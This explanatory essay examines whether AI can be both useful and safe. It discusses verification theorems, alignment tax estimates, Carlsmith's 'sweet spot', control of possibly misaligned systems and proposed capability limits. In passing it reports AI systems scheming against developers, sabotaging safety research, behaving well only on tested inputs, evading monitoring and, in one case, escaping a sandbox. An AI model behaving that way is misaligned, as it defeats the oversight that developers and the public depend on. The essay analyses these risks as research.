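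An AI's silence can also reveal information. In another example, where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, the AI has an incentive to announce that a defender is strong whenever this is true. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

All of this concerns misuse by a human attacker, whereas the safety-capability dilemma concerns an AI whose own aims may be wrong. The AI in the model already aims to help the defender, but it can't tell who is asking, and better values would not change that. An AI with perfect aims would face the same trade-off as an oracle with unknown aims, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

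The remedies also differ, because developers can drop the third condition without making the AI any weaker. They already give some of their strongest models only to approved users at first. An AI could also ask questions that would be easier for a genuine defender to answer than for an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker may pretend to be a defender for as long as the advice is worth the effort.

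### No checker works for every system

The papers with the broadest conclusions rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a property that some programs have and others lack, such as never doing harm.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. A checker that could judge every program would have to settle every question of this kind.

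A gatekeeper can work without judging every program. Pérez-Acle proves that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can leave out harmless programs that nobody needs. eBPF, a system for extending the core of an operating system, has a gatekeeper like this. It admits an extension only if it can prove that the extension is safe.

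Hard cases were also rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. This result is less reassuring if the programs come from an AI with bad aims, which might write hard cases deliberately. A gatekeeper that requires a proof would still reject those cases.

Rice's theorem implies that every reliable checker fails to certify some safe system. It does not imply that no checker can certify any useful system, though the two claims are often confused. The systems that defeat a checker may be ones that nobody wants to build, such as the harmful version of G.

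Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes this mistake about AI systems that rewrite themselves. The paper proves that if a rule for updating programs makes at least one safe program unsafe, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will change its safety. Rice's theorem applies because whether a program stays safe after the update is a property of its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

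A small example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it answers every question and never answers 0. Let each update add 1 to all of a program's answers, with one exception: a program that answers 7 to the first question becomes one that always answers 0. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every program. But a program that starts by answering 8 to every question will answer 9 after one update, 10 after the next, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

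The same can be true of a general AI. Suppose an AI can rewrite all of itself except a small outer program. This program replaces a message with "no answer" if the message is on a forbidden list or takes too long to produce. A proof about the outer program guarantees that no forbidden message gets out, however the AI changes. People still have to know which messages to forbid. This is the old problem with low-bandwidth oracles, but Rice's theorem doesn't make it unsolvable.

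Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of this. An algorithm can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though this may take too long to be practical. The theorem about updates may also fail to apply if designers allow only certain kinds of self-modification, though the system would then be less able to improve itself. A bounded design is meant to impose such restrictions.

The paper also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and so just as hard to verify. But a supervisor can require a proof, and a small proof checker can check the work of a far more capable system. A further theorem shows that an unsafe system can pass every test at every stage of its development. The theorem covers only checkers that see a system's answers to a finite set of questions and never its code. An unsafe system can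 fool such a checker by behaving well on exactly those questions. This is a problem for testing language models, whose inner workings are hard to read, but it does not rule out better ways of reading them.

### The proofs in *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further and claims five independent proofs that machine learning cannot produce safe, highly capable AI. The soundest is about how hard it is to check that a system is safe. Suppose a logical formula has *m* true-or-false variables, and a system acts safely on a combination of their values exactly when that combination makes the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* combinations. With 100 variables, checking them one by one would take more than 10^30 checks. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula, so nobody knows a fast way to certify every system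 either.

Yao expects the objection that such cases may be rare, and replies that a capable AI with bad aims will look for inputs on which it can do harm. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but the theorem is about the worst system. Developers choose which system to build, so they need to find only one that is useful and that they can check.

Another proof, by Yao, is meant to show that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would never find them. Yao argues that some small change can always make a safe network unsafe. But a network that is safe by some margin stays safe if the change is small enough. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim, since 186 of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe systems had zero volume, a random sample would almost never contain one.

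Yao then tries to extend results about perfect safety to systems allowed a small error rate. The proof assumes that every system meeting a loose standard also meets a stricter one, when the reverse is true.

Another theorem is that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can make safe. This is false, because the list could include a technique that makes every system safe by replacing it with one that does nothing harmful or useful, like Yudkowsky's rock. A true version would have to require that the system stay useful, which is the half of the dilemma missing from the theorem.

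The claim closest to the dilemma is that training an AI to be more capable generally makes it less safe. Yao argues for this only informally, saying that capability comes from learning broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions to them. Training for capability may reduce safety in some cases, but this is not a general law. In the SafeLife experiments, a penalty on side effects sometimes raised the agent's reward as well.

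### What a proof for one design would need

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) comes closer to the right kind of theorem, because it defines usefulness as well as safety and concerns a particular design. An AI proposes a series of changes to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. At step *n*, δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and *u*ₙ is the probability that it accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that risk stays bounded, and the sum of the *u*ₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends.

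Suppose first that the gate is a classifier, which judges a change by features that safe and unsafe changes share to some extent. To accept fewer unsafe changes, it then has to reject more safe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality,

*u*ₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β,

where *C* and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is less than 1. For example, let δₙ be 0.01/*n*², *C* be 4 and β be 0.75. The *u*ₙ then add up to at most 0.33. Even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would on average accept less than one of them, however long it ran. Scrivens proves that the total is always finite if the risk falls at least as fast as some power of *n* greater than 1, provided that the two kinds of change overlap enough. If the risk falls more slowly, a classifier may be able to meet both conditions, though its improvements would come very slowly.

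A gate that accepts only changes proven safe avoids the conflict. Suppose the present system is safe by a margin *m*, and a change of size *x* can use up at most *L* × *x* of that margin. The gate can then accept every change smaller than *m*/*L* at no risk. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, such a gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, though the guarantee depended on an estimate of *L*. The dilemma therefore applies to one kind of gate but not another, at least by Scrivens's measure of usefulness. That measure counts accepted changes regardless of how much each one improves the system, so a gate could accept many tiny changes and still leave the system too weak for the work people need it to do.

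A theorem proving the dilemma for a bounded design would have to specify a job that people need done and a catastrophe they fear. It would then have to show that, at every setting of the limit, any system able to do the job, including one that developers have deliberately made easy to check, could also cause the catastrophe if its aims were wrong. The quantilizer bound does not prove this, because it shows when a safety guarantee stops holding, not when a catastrophe becomes possible.

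For some rewards and impacts, no value of λ makes the low-impact agent with three possible acts choose the useful act. This is a small proof of the right kind, but it covers only one measure of impact in one tiny world. A proof for the whole design would have to show the same conflict for every measure that doesn't depend on human values, which Shah proposed but did not prove.

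## A sharp line or a gradual cost

In the safety-capability dilemma, a sharp line separates systems too weak to help from dangerous ones. Many people who work on AI safety think in terms of an alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that people give up to make a system safe. On this view, developers could make almost any system safe by giving up enough of these, and the amount needed changes as systems improve.

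Both views can be stated in terms of *T*(*c*), the least safety work, such as monitoring and computer security, that makes a system of capability *c* safe enough. According to the dilemma, *T*(*c*) is more than anyone could manage at every *c* high enough to be useful. People who think the required work increases gradually with capability believe it is manageable over at least part of that range.

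Safety work can also mean giving the system better aims. A system made safe that way is not a bounded design, so a low tax would not by itself show that limits are enough.

### Safety tax functions

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on AI strategy, calls a relationship of this kind a safety tax function. The amount people need to invest in safety depends on how powerful a technology is and how confident they want to be that it is safe. Whether they stay safe then depends on how much they can invest in capability and in safety, and on whether competitors can agree to keep the two in proportion.

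The largest share of effort that safety requires at any stage matters more than the average across stages. Suppose developers can agree to devote up to 40% of their effort to safety, and the required share is 10% for early AGI, 60% for moderate superintelligence and 20% for strong superintelligence. The average requirement of 30% is within their limit, but they fail at the middle stage because it requires 60%.

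AI can also change its own safety tax, because it may help people do research and negotiate treaties, which better solar panels do little to help with. Suppose a laboratory needs one safety researcher for every ten people working on capability, and the need for safety work grows in proportion to capability work. If AI makes capability work ten times as productive and safety work only twice as productive, the laboratory needs five safety researchers for every ten people working on capability. If AI helps safety work more than capability work, the tax falls.

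Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. A system about as clever as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build up power of its own, and AI research takes so much hardware that it would be hard to run a rival laboratory in secret. It might try to steer a leading laboratory from inside, but the staff can watch for that.

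He expects that by the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of how to supervise minds smarter than their supervisors. Developers may also have learned to build systems whose design makes their thinking safe and that need little oversight.

In between, the systems can do great harm and the methods are immature. Progress is also likely to be most uneven at this stage, because AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will automate capability research first, since success there is easier to measure. Researchers can judge a new training method by whether it raises a test score, but recognising a safer direction for alignment research may take something like philosophical skill.

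The falling part of this curve is the most doubtful. It assumes that moderately superintelligent systems do trustworthy safety research, so people reach the low tax only if they have already done the safety work required where the tax is high. A new kind of AI could also make the old methods obsolete. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about the shape, and published it partly so that others could say where they thought the peak was.

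### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how far AI could do the extra work that safety requires. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, people use safe AI to improve three abilities: developing new systems safely, judging how risky they are, and holding back development when necessary.

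AI-assisted safety work has to keep up with AI capabilities. Suppose people can safely handle systems up to level 10, the best system is at level 8, and each new generation adds three levels. If safety work also raises the safe limit by three levels per generation, the margin of two remains. If it raises the limit by only two, the margin is gone after two generations, and the third is too capable to handle safely unless people delay it.

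Carlsmith's sweet spot is a zone of development that meets two conditions:

- The best AI systems are capable enough to improve those three abilities radically, if people can get them to do the work.
- The systems have no real chance of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures that people have taken.

Better countermeasures therefore widen the zone, and AI can help provide them, for example by repairing insecure software. The zone may also vary by job. AI might, for instance, be able to help governments reach agreements before it can do alignment research.

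If people can pause development only once or for a short time, Carlsmith thinks there is a case for pausing inside the sweet spot. If they paused earlier, they would have weaker AI to work with, and if they paused later, their systems could already take over. He doesn't find this conclusive. An early pause might make later ones easier by giving people practice, and there is good reason to doubt a developer who races ahead and promises to stop just before its systems could take over.

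He gives three ways in which the sweet spot could fail to help. It might not exist, because any system that can radically improve safety can also disempower humanity. This is the same dilemma applied to safety work. Developers might also pass through it too quickly. At the rate METR measured, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a sweet spot that covered a tenfold range would last about a year, or less if progress accelerated. Finally, the systems might have the necessary ability, but people might not be able to elicit it.

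Carlsmith's three core objections to relying on AI for safety work help explain these failures. People may be unable to judge whether the work is good, which he calls evaluation failure. Power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety research while doing other work well. And systems able to help might have "dangerous rogue options", meaning they could already take over.

Only the last of these is the safety-capability dilemma. A system far too weak to take over can still produce alignment research that nobody can evaluate, or secretly sabotage it. Evaluation failure and sabotage therefore raise the usefulness threshold without changing the danger threshold, and could eliminate the sweet spot between the two. Better evaluation would help with both problems, but not with a system that can seize power.

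Carlsmith also worries that the skills needed for safety research may arrive much later than those needed for capability research, that there may be too little time to use them, and that companies may not invest enough.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that these categories describe what people say about AI more than how future AI systems will behave. Objections may fall into three groups because of how people talk to each other. He accepted a single scale of capability in a toy model, although AlphaFold shows that capability has many dimensions. He was more critical of the "safety range", Carlsmith's term for the highest capability that an actor can develop safely. A company that did everything right could safely build a more capable system than a real company with ordinary coordination failures. Different companies also have different ranges, and humanity's survival depends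 on all of them. Capability and safety are not independent either, since most work on one affects the other.

Carlsmith answered that the series risked being too anchored in existing debate, but asked what it had left out or got wrong as a result. He had mentioned the multiple actors and several of the other complications in an earlier essay, and had tried more complex frameworks before choosing a simple one. He still found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that safety has to keep up.

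The answer is reasonable for a framework meant to organise a discussion. Wentworth's point about multiple actors matters more when people use the framework to make plans, because a sweet spot for the most careful laboratory may not be one for its least careful rival.

### Whether an AI that could solve alignment could also rebel

The best argument that no AI can be both strong enough to be useful and weak enough to be safe concerns solving alignment, the job people most want such an AI to do. The AI would have to outdo the best human experts at AI research and reason well about questions whose answers nobody can check. Many copies of such a system, working at high speed, might be able to take over the world or build a successor that could.

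It would also be hard to keep the AI ignorant of its own aims. Human instructions conflict and leave gaps, and the AI would get nothing done if it asked a person about each conflict, so it has to be good at reconciling competing values, including its own. Its work would consist of thinking, perhaps for the equivalent of years, about what AI systems want and why. If its aims differed from its developers', it would probably find out, and would then have a reason not to help.

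Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call the plan "an ordering error" because, they argue, people have to achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to achieve it. Defenders of the argument add that even if a narrow range of AI systems is both safe and strong enough to be useful, developers lack the tools to build within that range and would not stop there in a race.

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be misaligned. He claims that people can get a lot of partial help with safety research from weaker systems while keeping them under control. He accepts part of the argument, agreeing that if people handed all safety research over to an AI, it could take over almost by definition. He doesn't expect systems too weak to rebel to fully automate the research, and he doesn't rely on misaligned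 systems failing to notice their own aims.

That help would go towards aligning systems only just capable enough to take over safety research, which is a smaller goal than aligning a superintelligence. These systems would have to pursue the intended aims even on open-ended tasks, and they would then work on their successors. Greenblatt estimates about a 40% chance that systems at this level would scheme against their developers by default, and he thinks further work could lower it.

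Greenblatt illustrates what a successful handover would provide. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 60,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, and assigns 20% of them to safety. Those 12,000 would each do about eight years of work in two months, and 25 years in six. He thinks this would probably be enough, unless capability advanced extremely fast or alignment proved very difficult.

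The calculation assumes that the systems are already almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants, so it shows how valuable the handover would be but not that people can achieve it. Critics doubt that people can, because aligning even a weak AI thoroughly might take the same deep understanding as aligning a strong one. They also see no reason why AI should help safety as much as capability, when companies have more incentive to use it for capability.

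If alignment consists of many tasks that people can check separately, weaker AI systems can do a large share of them. If it needs a few discoveries that only a dangerously capable mind could make, weaker systems will finish the easy tasks and leave the hard ones. The argument from rebellion is strong against giving one AI the whole job, but much weaker against using a system to run experiments, find faults in other systems or verify software. Greenblatt himself would distrust anyone who put the risk of his approach below 3% without the option of a long pause.

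### Many small improvements instead of one pivotal act

Christiano and Critch reject the demand that any single system perform a pivotal act. Christiano wrote in 2022, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that people could greatly reduce the risk from unaligned AI without any particular act being pivotal, and that looking for a pivotal act leads to "unrealistic stories of the future". Carlsmith suggests "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each contribute modestly.

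In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One laboratory could impose this on the world, which would be a pivotal act. Several states and companies could instead design and build the devices and install them in their own territory. Critch calls this a pivotal process and thinks it would be safer, because people would not have to change the whole world at once.

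He also thinks planning a pivotal act is dangerous in itself. A laboratory that intends to destroy everyone else's GPUs will frighten its rivals, who may then hurry to act first. It also has to employ people willing to break into other companies and violate borders, and its managers might worry about what such people would do to them.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor and control every computer in the world, and he asked what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether "more secure" meant that superhuman AI systems had rewritten the world's software. If so, the process might need an AI as dangerous as the one it was meant to stop.

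Another commenter questioned whether the network could be secure. To recognise a rogue AI, it would need complex software that takes in a lot of data and receives regular updates, which would give an intruder many ways in. A security specialist in the same discussion pointed out that people can already build simple devices that are very hard to hack, by making their code unchangeable and giving them few inputs. That may protect the device that emits the pulse, but it helps less with the software that decides when to fire.

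Critch and Christiano have an answer to Yudkowsky's argument that if a weak AI could save the world, people could already do it without AI. Sometimes people lack labour more than ability. Programmers can prove that one important program is secure, but they can't do this for all the world's important software. A system no cleverer than they are could, if it were cheap and fast enough. No single proof would be pivotal, but together they might make it much harder for a rogue AI to spread.

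This doesn't help when people don't want to stop. A million competent assistants cannot make a company give up a dangerous project if its directors and government want to continue. Small improvements might persuade them or make an agreement easier to enforce, but the process must eventually restrain even the least willing developer. Defenders of pivotal acts can reasonably ask which of the small steps would restrain that developer.

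### What safety has cost so far

Early measurements of the alignment tax in language models were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that simple measures, such as a prompt showing how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves, did not harm the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF made small models worse at many tasks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, did better after RLHF when they had to answer without worked examples, and as well as before when they were given a few.

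Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that RLHF made OpenAI's GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. They removed much of the loss by mixing some of the original training into RLHF. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, the extra training took about 1.6% as much computing as the original training.

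In these cases the tax was negative, since training that made the models better behaved also made them more useful. But much of the training taught them to follow instructions, which users want anyway, so the results are weaker evidence about safety measures that users don't want, such as refusing a request.

The loss of ability has been clearer in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to reason, then trained it to be safe in two ways. The SafeChain examples contained careful reasoning about each request, while the DirectRefusal examples contained a very short thought followed by a refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

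| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason made it more capable and less safe. DirectRefusal made it very safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points, which left it worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful requests. A developer with only these two methods would face something close to the dilemma.

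Better training examples can reduce the loss of reasoning ability. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of reasoning from written safety policies. Safety improved by 40% on average across four tests, while reasoning fell by about 1%. The two studies used different models and tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the loss depends heavily on the training method.

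Measurements on agents are mixed too. Overman and Bayati's loosest limit did not reduce the reward in one text adventure but cut it by about a fifth in the other. MONA's coding agents wrote better programs than ordinary ones.

Companies have also begun to delay development for safety. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At the growth rate METR measured, a rival that kept going for those six weeks would extend its time horizon by about 30%, so even a short delay can put a company at a significant disadvantage in a race.

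These figures don't show how large the tax will be later. The studies of language models measured the tax for making them refuse harmful requests or behave well in tests, not for making a system safe if it wants power and can recognise a test. Reasoning training that more than triples the rate of harmful answers also shows that a new method can raise the tax after an old one has lowered it. Both sides expect the tax to be small today. Cotton-Barratt puts the peak at a level of capability that developers have not reached, and a believer in the dichotomy thinks the tax becomes prohibitive only as systems approach the danger threshold.

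### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on where to stop and do the extra work that safety requires before going further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the limits be based partly on how well a model predicts text. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict.

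During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss.

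Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of monitoring models to become less effective. He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

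Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a sandbox. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

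The proposal treats the danger threshold much as Carlsmith does, as something people can raise with better countermeasures. If the proposal worked, it would keep developers in the sweet spot for longer and reduce competitive insufficiency, because rivals would have to stop too. But enforcing the limit would require a way to measure what it restricts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss reflects only pretraining, not what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. The table shows his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

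| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have allowed only o3, the more capable model. The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers could change their training so that the measured loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

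Comparing laboratories' losses is difficult even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −log *p* of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, and the second would seem much closer to a limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

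A limit on loss would also leave a lot of room for progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that had the same perplexity before reasoning training, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into methods the limit didn't restrict.

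Even so, slower progress could matter, because the range in question may be narrow. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own computer code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, a model would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68, and at the new rate about seven weeks. Seven weeks leaves little time to find out which abilities have appeared, let alone to negotiate a pause.

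Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring bears on where the danger threshold lies, and the speedup in AI research bears on how quickly developers are approaching it. To find the lower edge of a sweet spot, developers would also need to measure how much the same models speed up safety research.
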